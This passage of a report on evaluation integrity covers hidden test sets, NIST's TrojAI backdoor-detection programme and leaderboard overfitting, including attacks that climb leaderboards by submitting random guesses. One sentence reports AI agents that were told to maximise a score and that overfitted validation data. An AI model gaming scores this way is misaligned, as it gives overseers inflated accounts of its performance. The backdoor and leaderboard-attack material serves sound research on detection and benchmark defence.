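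A program can also adapt to the test set while it runs. In 2024 each program received the list of all the images at once, so it could have examined the whole set before scoring any of it. Sending the images one by one makes this harder, but a program that keeps running can still store earlier images. An organiser can check for this by running the program again with the images in a different order. If the scores change by more than rounding error, the program is either using earlier images or partly random. Restarting the program for each image will stop it from using earlier ones.

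This arrangement takes more work than releasing the images. The organiser has to provide the hardware, help teams whose programs fail, and protect its server from software written by strangers. The teams also have to trust the organiser. A company that enters hands over a working product, and the *evaluation criteria* name Facephi, a possible competitor, as the provider of the platform. Entrants would also find it hard to verify that the organisers had deleted the models afterwards, as IJCB reported in 2025.

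### TrojAI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a stricter version of this arrangement for TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors in AI models. A model with a backdoor, or trojan, behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. For example, an image classifier might read traffic signs correctly except when a sign carries a red polygon. A TrojAI detector examines an entire model and estimates the probability that it has a backdoor, so each item in the test set is an AI model. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models built for the tests, roughly half with backdoors.

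The programme decided against sending the test models to the research teams because researchers could then have adjusted their methods or even solved cases themselves, and the aim was to develop automatic detectors. According to NIST's *Submission*, a team instead packs its detector into a container and shares the file with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checks for new files every few minutes and copies each one to a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no network access. The server then starts the container separately for each test model and gives it an empty folder for temporary files. If the container produces no answer for a model, NIST enters a probability of 0.5.

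Teams can first debug their containers on a separate server that uses only public data. On the real test, NIST suppresses the program's log output, because a program could copy test data into it. Teams receive their overall scores and their counts of correct and incorrect decisions at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. According to Reese and colleagues, teams could submit about every 12 hours.

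In most rounds, the programme split its models into a public training set and two sequestered sets, a test set and a holdout set. Teams saw their test set scores during the round, while NIST used the holdout set to check for overfitting. Both sequestered sets came from the same production process, so a detector that does clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set has probably been fitted to the test set. The NTIRE contest did not allow this comparison because its private set was deliberately harder.

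NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set, because several of them also met the success criterion on the holdout set. This first use of the holdout set was fairly crude, since a team can do noticeably worse on it and still pass. Reese and colleagues later compared the scores directly for a round from February 2021, with 288 test models and 288 holdout models, and plotted every submission by three teams over time. The detectors often did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. In that round, at least, the teams seem to have learned little about the test set from their scores.

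Good results on hidden models did not always carry over to other models. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the rounds before and after it, although another team's later detectors transferred better. In a 2024 round on large language models, four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0, but the official test had only 12 models, so these scores were not strong evidence. Reese and colleagues then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. In a question-answering round with 240 test models, the median drop in AUC from a similar change was less than 0.05. NIST's *Results* states that the leaderboard describes performance on one dataset and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

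The most successful detectors arguably tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model, which takes much more computing than looking for statistical oddities in its weights. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor without damaging the model, and think the traditional detection methods are infeasible for today's largest language models.

Running all this took a server with six graphics processors, later replaced by four newer ones, and a team to maintain it. Each research team had to name a contact at its institution whom NIST could call if a container did something unusual. Participants also had to accept that NIST's *License* allows its staff to use submitted containers for internal, unpublished experiments, for example to design later rounds.

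### Standing evaluations

NIST has run several standing evaluations, which have no closing date, for biometric software. One is *IREX 10*, which measures how well software identifies people by their irises. It does not test attack detectors, but the same procedure would suit them. Any company or university can take part for free by signing an agreement and sending NIST its software in encrypted form. NIST then runs the software on images that stay at the institute. The main test searches for people in a database of 500,000.

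Each developer may submit once every four calendar months. In the 2025 identity-card competition, by comparison, participants in the open-set track averaged seven submissions each in about nine weeks. The limit gives developers few chances to adjust their software to the test, but they can keep submitting for years, so the limit matters more the longer the same images stay in use.

For participants, the risks and possible abuses are much the same as in a competition that runs their programs. The main difference is that the institute has to guard the data, maintain the machines and keep old results comparable with new ones over the long term. Since September 2025, NIST has run the entries on a newer operating system. Numerical software turned out to run more slowly there on identical hardware, and NIST has marked the newer timings as provisional. It also closed the evaluation for November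 2026 to introduce new time limits. A university group that organises one competition a year would struggle to do this work. Companies also find it easier to trust an institute with their software if it has no products in the market.

### What hiding cannot remove

A team can have material from the same source as a hidden test without seeing the test itself. All four NTIRE image sets, including the private one, used faces from CelebV-HQ, a public collection of celebrity videos. A team could have searched that collection for the original of a public test image and compared the two, which might have let it label many images automatically. Overlap is harder to trace with identity cards. Chile is one of the four test countries, and IDVC, a competitor from Santiago, used a private dataset for part of its 2024 entry. If that dataset contains Chilean cards, IDVC had an advantage that keeping the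 test images secret could not remove. Organisers can at least ask every team which countries, devices and public collections its training data came from, and publish the answers.

The people who make the attacks know which printers, screens and editing methods they used. In 2024, Tapia and colleagues produced the test attacks under the same conditions as the attacks they used to train their own reference detectors, which gave those detectors an advantage. An organiser should exclude anyone who has seen the test set from competing, including colleagues in other departments. Keeping a list of everyone with access and publishing it with the results also helps.

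**Information in the results.** A team learns a little about the test set from every score, and a team that submits often can use the scores to guide its next changes. Teams can learn more from the published paper. The 2024 paper named the countries and the kinds of attack in the identity-card test. Because Tapia and colleagues kept essentially the same test set in 2025, a company entering the open-set track knew a year in advance which countries' cards to collect. An organiser who wants to reuse a test set could withhold such details until its last year, but readers would not know before then which cards the ranking applies to. Adding a country each year and reporting its results separately would avoid much of this problem.

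## Repeated submissions and the public leaderboard

A hidden test set becomes less reliable as the organiser returns more scores on it, because teams use each score to decide what to submit next. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged that entries might have begun to overfit to those tasks. Such adaptive overfitting occurs when a developer responds to earlier scores and the system improves more on the test set than on new data from the same source.

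### A bound for detectors fixed in advance

Suppose that the teams finish $k$ detectors, each with a fixed threshold, before anyone collects the test images. On $n$ independent images, a detector's measured error will differ somewhat from its true error, the rate it would have on an unlimited supply of such images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance of a difference larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Adding up this chance for all $k$ detectors gives

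$$\Pr(\text{at least one error rate is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 5,000 genuine images, the measured BPCER of a single detector is within 1.9 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The margin grows to 2.8 points for 49 detectors at once and 3.3 points for 1,000. An organiser can therefore test many fixed detectors on one set.

The sum only covers a list of detectors that does not depend on the test images. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies entries that each depend on earlier scores. A BPCER measured on 5,000 images can take 5,001 values, and a team could respond to each value with a different second entry. The list must then include 5,001 possible second entries, about 25 million possible third entries and more than $10^{22}$ possible seventh entries. This raises the margin for seven entries to 7.4 points, from 2.4 for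 seven fixed detectors. For 49 entries by one team, the margin is about 20 points.

These margins are only the limits that can be proved mathematically, and most teams' scores will be much closer to their true performance. But large errors are possible, and a team needs no skill to produce them.

### Random guesses that climb the leaderboard

Blum and Hardt describe a participant who knows nothing about the task, which is to label each of $n$ test items 0 or 1. The participant does the following:

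1. Write $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Submit each list and note its error.
3. Discard every list with an error above 50%.
4. For each item, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

On 4,000 items, the lists that survive are right about 50.6% of the time, purely by luck. A majority vote adds up these small advantages. If each of $m$ lists has an advantage $\varepsilon$ over guessing, the vote has an advantage of roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$, as long as this is small. Here $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and about half of the $k$ lists survive, so the leaderboard error of the final entry is below 50% by an amount of order

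$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 labels determined the leaderboard. The final entry looked much better than chance on those 4,000, but its true error was still 50%, and it did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, tried a slightly stronger version that reverses the unlucky lists instead of discarding them. On 1,000 items, its leaderboard accuracy rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Under a normal approximation, the expected leaderboard accuracy after $k$ submissions on $n$ items is $\Phi(0.8\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. That gives 79% for Zheng's case, 60% for 400 submissions on 4,000 items, and 51% for seven submissions on 5,000.

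Keeping the images secret does not prevent this. A team can submit a program that computes a number from each image's pixels and a secret key, and outputs "genuine" if the number is even. The organiser's server runs it like any other detector, but its outputs are effectively random. The final entry contains all the keys and combines the corresponding outputs by vote.

Nobody would win a competition this way, because real detectors are far better than guessing. But a team could start from a good detector and randomise only its uncertain answers. Ordinary tuning can have a milder version of this effect. A team that tries several random seeds and image sizes, and keeps whatever raises the score, will keep some changes that help only on these cards.

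### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to return less information. Their Ladder algorithm works on any error rate that is an average over the test items:

1. Choose a step size $\eta$, such as 0.01, and set the displayed score $R_0$ to infinity.
2. Receive entry $t$ and measure its error on the test set.
3. If the error is below $R_{t-1} - \eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and make that the new displayed score $R_t$.
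4. Otherwise, leave the displayed score as it was, so $R_t = R_{t-1}$.
5. Show $R_t$ to the team, and return to line 2 for the next entry.

Here is a run with seven invented entries and a step of 0.01:

| Entry | Measured error | Must be below | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2437 | – | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.2389 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.2512 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.2286 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.2241 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
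| 6 | 0.2187 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.2203 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Entry 2 was slightly better than entry 1 and entry 3 was worse, but the team sees 0.24 both times and can't tell them apart. With ordinary scores, the team would have kept the change it made in entry 2, though the improvement may have been luck.

The displayed score can fall only about $1/\eta$ times, so there are fairly few different score histories a team could see, and fairly few entries it could make in response. The random-guess attack soon stops producing feedback, because each list of guesses that lowers the score makes it harder for the next list to lower it further.

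Blum and Hardt state their guarantee in terms of the leaderboard error, which is the largest gap, at any time in the competition, between the displayed score and the true error of the best entry so far. With a suitable step size, this gap is with high probability at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

however the team chooses its entries. The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for fixed entries.

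The Ladder's precision improves only with the cube root of the test set's size, so fine steps need very large test sets. Zheng simplifies the Ladder to "show each team its best score so far, rounded to $\eta$" and gives a rule of thumb that a precision $\eta$ of 0.1 needs about 1,000 test items and a precision of 0.01 about a million. By that rule, 5,000 genuine cards support steps of about 6 percentage points, which is too coarse to separate the best entries in the identity-card series.

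For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version that calculates the step from the submissions. A new entry must beat the best one so far by $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the image-by-image differences between their errors. If two detectors disagree on 2% of 5,000 cards, the step is about 0.2 points. The rule is roughly a significance test at the 0.15 level, and it has no formal guarantee. Blum and Hardt used it to replay 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest, and no team in the top ten moved by more than two places. But Zheng found a way to climb a leaderboard that uses this version too, by swapping pairs of answers in an initial guess.

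### An attack on the Ladder, and noisier scores

When the Ladder displays a new score, the score is nearly exact, and the team knows which entry changed it. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that exploits this in contests with little data, such as those on patients' brain scans. The attacker has many candidate measurements and submits one simple model for each. The last submission to change the displayed score used a measurement that fits the leaderboard data well, perhaps by chance. The attacker keeps that measurement, tries adding each of the others in turn, again keeps the last one that changed the score, and repeats the process.

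The attack was tested on simulated data with 1,000 measurements of 120 subjects, about a third of whom were in the leaderboard set. None of the measurements were related to the quantity to be predicted. After ten rounds the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, on a scale where a useless model should get about 1. The Ladder failed badly here, but ten rounds take almost 10,000 submissions, which few organisers would miss. The result is better evidence that the Ladder needs a submission cap than that it fails in an ordinary contest.

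Their variant, LadderBoot, uses the same test for improvement but adds noise to the score it releases. It draws $n$ items at random from the test results, with replacement, and averages their errors. It does this $b$ times and releases the mean of the $b$ averages. If the new entry is not a clear improvement, the team gets a newly resampled score for its previous best entry. With $b=10$, the attacker could no longer easily find the submissions that mattered, but with 100 or 1,000 repetitions the noise was too small to hide them. For a BPCER of 23% on 5,000 cards, ten repetitions add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, which an honest team would hardly mind.

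A team could remove the noise by submitting the same entry many times and averaging the scores. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore recommend a cap, or a check for duplicates, with either algorithm. As an illustration, they suggest that an organiser who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot, but they leave the safe number as an open problem. For scores that are not simple averages, they replace the significance test with one based on resampling. BPCER100 is such a score because its threshold depends on the attacks.

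Hardt (2017) notes in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that these variants have no better theoretical guarantee than the original. Adding a particular kind of noise to both the comparison and the released score improves the guarantee from order $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ mostly neutralised the random-guess attack. With 5,000 cards, that standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points, which is again too much for a close contest.

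The Ladder's protection also depends on using a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that if users may weight the criteria as they like, the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, making thousands of submissions to each. When the feedback showed only new records on one combined score, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. When the feedback showed separate results for each task, this happened in 95% of trials. The identity-card platform computes the EER, three BPCER values and AV_Rank. The organisers could return only AV_Rank, since it alone decides the winner and its weights are fixed.

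### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that has hosted data-science contests since 2010, is a good place to look for adaptive overfitting because it divides each test set in two. Teams see their scores on the public part throughout the contest. Scores on the private part determine the winner and stay hidden until the end. If teams have overfitted to the public part, they should score worse on the private part.

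In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting. Among contests scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247) was on predicting votes, and it showed no visible gap between public and private scores. In the four accuracy-scored contests with the most submissions, the gap for the best tenth of submissions was about one percentage point at most, and in one of these contests the private scores were higher.

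Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps, and all five had flawed data. In one, the public and private parts came from different distributions. Three had a public or private part of only 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, and they doubt that limiting submissions makes results more reliable.

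Their evidence does not exclude small effects. Most of the contests they examined closely had more large gaps than they would expect by chance, especially among the top entries. An effect below one point is negligible for most purposes, but it could decide a contest as close as the top of the 2025 open-set track.

Individual teams do overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) describe a contest on forecasting Walmart's sales. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public scores. Sales did not rise as expected in the final period, so this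 mild tuning became a serious mistake, and some of the public top 100 fell far down the table. Across all contests, Bönisch and Losaria find that scores moved by 5–10% of the range of public scores on average. This average counts movements in both directions, including those due to chance, so it is compatible with the finding of little overfitting.

One reason Blum and Hardt suggest for why overfitting is rare is that people who react only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea with AI agents that develop models by trial and error. Some agents saw full scores, while others were told only whether each attempt beat the best so far. Over eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well or better, so the extra detail in full scores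 was not much help. But when agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints had a validation result more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Entrants competing for prize money have a similar incentive to maximise their scores, but they do not have access to the validation data.

### Private testing and selective disclosure

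A team can gain from many entries without learning anything from the scores, by submitting several versions and reporting only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) document this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested at least 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

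Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure the benefit of repeated submissions. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the stated uncertainty of about 20 points each way, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would still gain from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions, but the experiment can't separate it from luck.

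This evidence is compatible with the Kaggle study. A Kaggle team also picks its best public entry, but Kaggle then scores that entry again on private data, so any luck in the public score no longer counts. Chatbot Arena had no second measurement, and the identity-card competition doesn't have one either.

### Why security competitions may differ

An identity-card competition with 49 submissions gives entrants far fewer chances to overfit the leaderboard than a Kaggle contest with tens of thousands, but it lacks conditions that kept overfitting small on Kaggle.

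The test sets are smaller, and even smaller when counted by independent items. The identity-card set has only 20 card versions, so it resembles the contest with seven brains, and a change that happens to suit one version improves results on many images at once. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which improvements on validation data often shrank on test data, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer.

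The scores are also more fragile than accuracy, because BPCER100 depends on a threshold set by only the 190 or so most convincing attacks. A team that learns to reject a few dozen of them can lower its threshold and accept many more genuine cards without getting any better at detecting new attacks. The competition has used the same test set in more than one edition, so a team can also apply what it learned the year before.

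Finally, a company that wins first place can advertise it to banks, and some entrants are experts in defeating security systems. Roelofs and colleagues studied mostly ordinary participants on one website and leave open whether EvalAI, on which the identity-card platform is based, would show the same pattern. Nothing in the published results suggests that an identity-card team attacked the leaderboard.

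### The 2025 identity-card edition

The seven participants in the 2025 open-set track made 49 submissions. Tapia and colleagues returned the error rates after each submission but published only each participant's best. This resembles Zheng's simplified Ladder, except that the competition rounds error rates to 0.01 percentage points. A single genuine card changes the BPCER by 0.02 points, so its effect is still visible after rounding.

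A team with seven submissions can do little adaptive overfitting. Even the random-guess attack would gain only about one point. Taking the best of seven scores is a simpler source of bias, and its size is easy to estimate.

Suppose a team submits seven equally good detectors, each with a true BPCER100 of 23%, and their measured values vary independently. With 5,000 genuine images, each measured value has a standard error of about 0.60 percentage points.

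The best of seven independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard deviations better than the mean, so the team's best entry would look about 0.8 points better than it is. This estimate assumes the threshold is known. Interpolating between Incode's BPCER20 and BPCER100 suggests that uncertainty in the threshold about doubles the variance, which would raise the gain to roughly 1.2 points.

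Real entries by one team gain less because they are correlated. They usually share training data and most of their code, so they fail on many of the same cards. If the test set happens to contain few of those cards, all seven entries benefit equally, and choosing between them adds nothing. Only the part of the luck that differs between entries can be selected. If any two entries' chance errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gain is

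$$1.35 \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

The table gives the gain for different numbers of submissions, ignoring the threshold:

| Equally good entries | Gain if independent | Gain if $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 points | 0.11 points |
| 3 | 0.50 points | 0.16 points |
| 7 | 0.80 points | 0.25 points |
| 20 | 1.11 points | 0.35 points |

Incode, the winner, was 0.60 points ahead of the organisers' first baseline on BPCER100 and 0.04 points ahead on AV_Rank. Selection could account for the whole lead on AV_Rank, even if the entries were strongly correlated. Tapia and colleagues do not report how many submissions Incode made. If it made only one, there is no such bias. The baseline may have had a similar advantage, since the organisers chose its architecture for its strong results in their earlier experiments. If those results came from the same test set, both systems benefited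 from selection.

Incode's lead over the other participants is too large to be explained by selection among repeated submissions. Its AV_Rank was 14.76%, against 67.80% for IDVC, the next participant. In the fixed-data track, where nine participants made 25 submissions, the winner led by 3.1 points on AV_Rank, which is also too much for selection to explain.

### What an organiser can do

A cap on submissions is easy to explain and limits both adaptive overfitting and the gain from taking the best of several entries. It should apply to each organisation, because Zheng shows that a participant with many accounts can undo the Ladder's protection. Even a leaderboard without scores leaks information if it shows exact ranks. In Zheng's example, a participant with two accounts changes one answer at a time, watches which account is ahead, and eventually gets every answer right. Teams also need to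 find out whether their programs run, so a check on a few public images should not count towards the cap. The organiser should publish the number of submissions by each team and preferably all their scores, as Singh and colleagues recommend for Chatbot Arena.

Rounding scores to whole percentage points hides little useful information from honest teams, since the standard error on 5,000 cards is more than half a point. Rounding is weak protection on its own, because Blum and Hardt's proof still applies when scores are accurate only to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.4 points on 5,000 cards. It works better if the team also sees only its best score.

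An organiser could go further and return only "improved" or "not improved". Bertran and colleagues calculate a guarantee for a competition almost exactly the size of the 2025 open-set track, with 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 test items. With 95% confidence, the measured error of the first entry is within 2.4 percentage points of its true error, and that of the seventh improvement is within 4.7. These margins apply to error rates at a fixed threshold. They are too wide to decide a close contest, but they rule out a large gap between measured and true error.

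The best protection is to give feedback on one set, the progress set, and rank the teams on another, as Kaggle does. The identity-card organisers could put 1,000 of the 5,000 genuine cards in the progress set and keep 4,000 for the final ranking, dividing the attacks in the same proportion. At a BPCER of 23%, the standard error of the final score would rise only from 0.60 to 0.67 percentage points. On the progress set it would be 1.3 points, small enough for a team to see whether a major change helped. As with training data, all images of one person or card should go into the same set.

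The final set must be large enough to show whether a system has overfitted to the public leaderboard. *MS MARCO* (2021), on a benchmark for search engines, compares a public leaderboard of 5,793 queries with a private set of 45. The system ranked first on the public leaderboard came third or fourth on average on the private set, depending on the measure, but its rank on 45 queries was too uncertain to show whether it had overfitted. The public and final sets should also come from the same sources, as TrojAI's test and holdout sets do, and cards from any new country should go in a third set.

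Each team should name a single entry before the deadline, and the organiser should run it once on the final set. If teams may name five entries and keep the best result, selection inflates their scores again. The NTIRE deepfake challenge allowed only one submission on its public test for this reason. A rerun is justified only if the program crashed for technical reasons, and the organiser should decide that before looking at the score. A final set used this way returns one result per team instead of seven, so teams learn much less about it and the organiser can more safely reuse it the following year.

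## Separate tracks for shared and for unrestricted training data

A detector's score depends on its method and its training data. If each team brings its own data, the ranking can't show whether the winner's method or its data led to the higher score. Some organisers therefore run a fixed-data track and an open-set track, and score both on the same hidden test set.

A fixed-data track compares methods, because when everyone has the same images, a better score should come from a better network, image preparation or training. A bank choosing a detector learns little from these results, since a commercial detector will have been trained on far more than the supplied images. An open-set track compares whole systems, including their private training data. The bank can see which product did best, but researchers can't tell which part of the product produced the score.

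Facephi called the two tracks of the 2025 identity-card competition "Algorithms" and "Models", which fits this division. Tapia and colleagues also wanted the open-set track to show how the number of genuine images, the choice of countries and the variety of attacks affect how well a detector generalises. The results do not show this, for reasons that become clear from the entries.

### The shared training set

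The organisers used 155 card templates from 24 countries to build the training set for the fixed-data track. They erased the personal details in Photoshop and inserted invented names and numbers, faces from public face datasets, and signatures. Then they printed the cards on PVC and photographed the fronts.

| Class | Images | How the organisers made them |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3,000 | Photographs of the plastic cards |
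| Screen | 3,000 | Photographs of the cards shown on laptops, tablets and phones |
| Colour copy | 2,000 | Colour prints on paper, photographed |
| Grey copy | 1,000 | Greyscale prints on paper, photographed |
| Physical composite | 1,500 | Another face cut from paper and pasted on the card |
| Digital composite | 1,500 | Another face inserted with software |

None of the 12,000 images shows a real identity card. Each template appears in about 19 genuine photographs, so the set is much less varied than one would expect from its size.

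Teams in the fixed-data track could train only on these images, although the organisers accepted networks that others had pre-trained on different images. In the open-set track, teams could use any public, private or home-made data. Both tracks were open to companies and universities, according to Biometric Update's *ID card PAD competition at IJCB 2025 builds on lessons* (2025).

### Results with shared data

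All figures are percentages, and lower is better. AV_Rank decides the places.

| Place | Entry | AV_Rank | EER | BPCER10 | BPCER20 | BPCER100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dragons | 40.48 | 11.34 | 13.21 | 24.39 | 61.04 |
| 2 | Idiap | 43.62 | 14.12 | 18.30 | 30.81 | 61.43 |
| 3 | Baseline | 57.70 | 16.51 | 27.80 | 45.26 | 77.11 |
| 4 | IDCH | 59.25 | 21.66 | 39.36 | 51.66 | 71.75 |
| 5 | Asmodeus | 66.16 | 24.01 | 43.08 | 57.28 | 80.73 |
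| 6 | UNLJ-FRI-FE | 71.77 | 26.53 | 51.29 | 65.13 | 83.95 |
| 7 | IDVC | 74.71 | 22.41 | 46.86 | 65.59 | 91.33 |
| 8 | VISTeam | 78.85 | 36.30 | 61.88 | 73.09 | 89.09 |
| 9 | PADINO-v2 | 88.20 | 32.97 | 72.05 | 84.23 | 97.04 |

The paper's abstract gives the winner's EER as 11.44%, which is probably an error. Dragons marked the card's outline by hand in 500 training images and trained a network to find it. Their program cuts out the card, warps it to 336 by 336 pixels and passes it to CLIP, a large vision model pre-trained on captioned images from the web. They adapted CLIP with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. Even so, the detector would reject 61% of genuine cards at an APCER of 1%.

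Idiap also adapted CLIP with LoRA, but it used smaller images, at 224 by 224 pixels, and padded the cards to a square, whereas Dragons warped them. A fixed-data track can reveal such differences in preparation, and here they may account for most of the 3.1-point gap between the two teams.

IDCH and the organisers' baseline used the same network, EfficientNetV2-S, but IDCH also trained it to judge the image pixel by pixel. At the strictest operating point, IDCH rejected fewer genuine cards than the baseline (71.75% against 77.11%), but it rejected more at the other two. The teams may have differed in other details of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pixel-by-pixel training.

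The data were not completely equal either. CLIP had learned from a huge number of images outside the competition, and Idiap used a commercial program from PXL Vision to find the cards in the images. CLIP's pre-training may therefore explain the top results as much as either team's method does. Pre-training was not enough by itself, though, since IDVC and PADINO-v2 built on DINOv2, another large pre-trained vision model, and came seventh and ninth.

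### Results with unrestricted data

The open-set table includes three baselines and the best entry of 2024. Its counts of training images come from the teams' own descriptions and, for the baselines, from the organisers.

| Place | Entry | Training images | AV_Rank | EER | BPCER10 | BPCER20 | BPCER100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incode | about 218,000 | 14.76 | 6.36 | 2.56 | 9.08 | 23.04 |
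| 2 | Baseline 1 | 267,664 | 14.80 | 6.07 | 3.06 | 7.90 | 23.64 |
| 3 | Baseline 2 | 120,447 | 15.29 | 7.10 | 5.10 | 9.76 | 22.68 |
| 4 | Baseline 3 | 323,178 | 19.28 | 8.86 | 7.98 | 12.88 | 27.64 |
| 5 | IDVC | about 140,000 | 67.80 | 23.87 | 52.30 | 63.74 | 76.44 |
| 6 | Best of 2024 | – | 74.30 | 21.87 | 46.06 | 65.82 | 90.70 |
| 7 | Idiap | about 66,000 | 76.36 | 31.94 | 57.22 | 70.20 | 87.72 |
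| 8 | InvestigAI | 136,032 | 85.79 | 34.64 | 70.32 | 81.98 | 94.26 |
| 9 | PADINO-v2 | not given | 96.70 | 45.64 | 83.50 | 100 | 100 |

Incode's system first finds the card and recognises the type of document. Three networks then check it, one each for screens, paper copies and alterations. Two are convolutional networks, which analyse small areas of the image and combine the results, and one is a transformer, which relates patches from all over the image. Incode trained them on about 130,000 images of authentic documents, 37,000 screen attacks, 35,000 paper attacks and 16,000 altered documents. Most of the images came from real customers and fraud attempts, and the company added synthetic attacks to balance the classes.

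Tapia and colleagues attribute the win partly to this mixture of network types. But no other team trained the same mixture on different data, or different networks on Incode's data, so the win could equally be due entirely to the data.

### Plastic cards change sides

It is tempting to compare Dragons' 40.48% with Incode's 14.76% and call the difference the value of private data. The two figures are not comparable, because the 3,000 plastic cards in the test set are genuine in one track and print attacks in the other:

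| Label | Fixed-data track | Open-set track |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Print | 5,969 | 8,969 |
| Screen | 4,889 | 4,889 |
| Composite | 4,993 | 4,993 |
| Total | 23,851 | 23,851 |

The published error rates confirm that the organisers scored the tracks this way. With 5,000 genuine cards, every BPCER must be a multiple of 0.02%, as all those in the open-set table are. The fixed-data table includes values such as 13.21% and 24.39%, which are impossible with 5,000 cards but possible with 8,000.

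The effect on the scores can be very large. A detector that made no mistakes under the fixed-data rules, but gave plastic cards and real cards the same distribution of scores, would have an AV_Rank of 0% in the fixed-data track. In the open-set track, the 3,000 plastic cards are 15.9% of the 18,851 attacks, and the detector would accept them all. To bring its APCER down to 10%, it would have to reject 37.2% of the plastic cards and the same share of the real ones. The same calculation gives a BPCER20 of 68.6% and a BPCER100 of 93.7%. Its AV_Rank would therefore be 74.9%, which would have placed it behind IDVC in the open-set track.

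Conversely, a detector that is perfect under the open-set rules, and scores plastic cards like any other attack, would have an AV_Rank of 36.0% in the fixed-data track. It would still have beaten Dragons, despite rejecting more than a third of the cards that count as genuine in that track.

The organisers used two definitions because the fixed-data track follows public research datasets, which mostly use printed substitutes for real cards, while the open-set track follows commercial practice. A detector in the fixed-data track has to accept a print on plastic and reject a print on paper, which may be why paper prints were the hardest attack there. In the open-set track, screen attacks were the hardest.

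Both tracks use the same images, so the organisers could evaluate every entry under both definitions without rerunning any programs, provided they kept the individual scores. They could also report the BPCER on real cards separately from the BPCER on plastic ones. The figure for real cards would show how well a detector trained on substitutes handles the documents people carry.

### Whether more data wins

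Tapia and colleagues conclude that the numbers of cards, people and images all matter for results. Training set size alone explains rather little of the open-set ranking. Baseline 2, InvestigAI and IDVC each trained on 120,000 to 140,000 images, but their AV_Ranks were 15.29%, 85.79% and 67.80%.

Two teams entered both tracks and described their data well enough for a comparison. Idiap used the same CLIP model in both. For the open-set track, it added about 48,000 genuine images, 4,000 print attacks and 2,000 screen attacks from its own collection, mainly cards and passports from Switzerland and its neighbours. Its AV_Rank rose from 43.62% to 76.36%, and its EER more than doubled.

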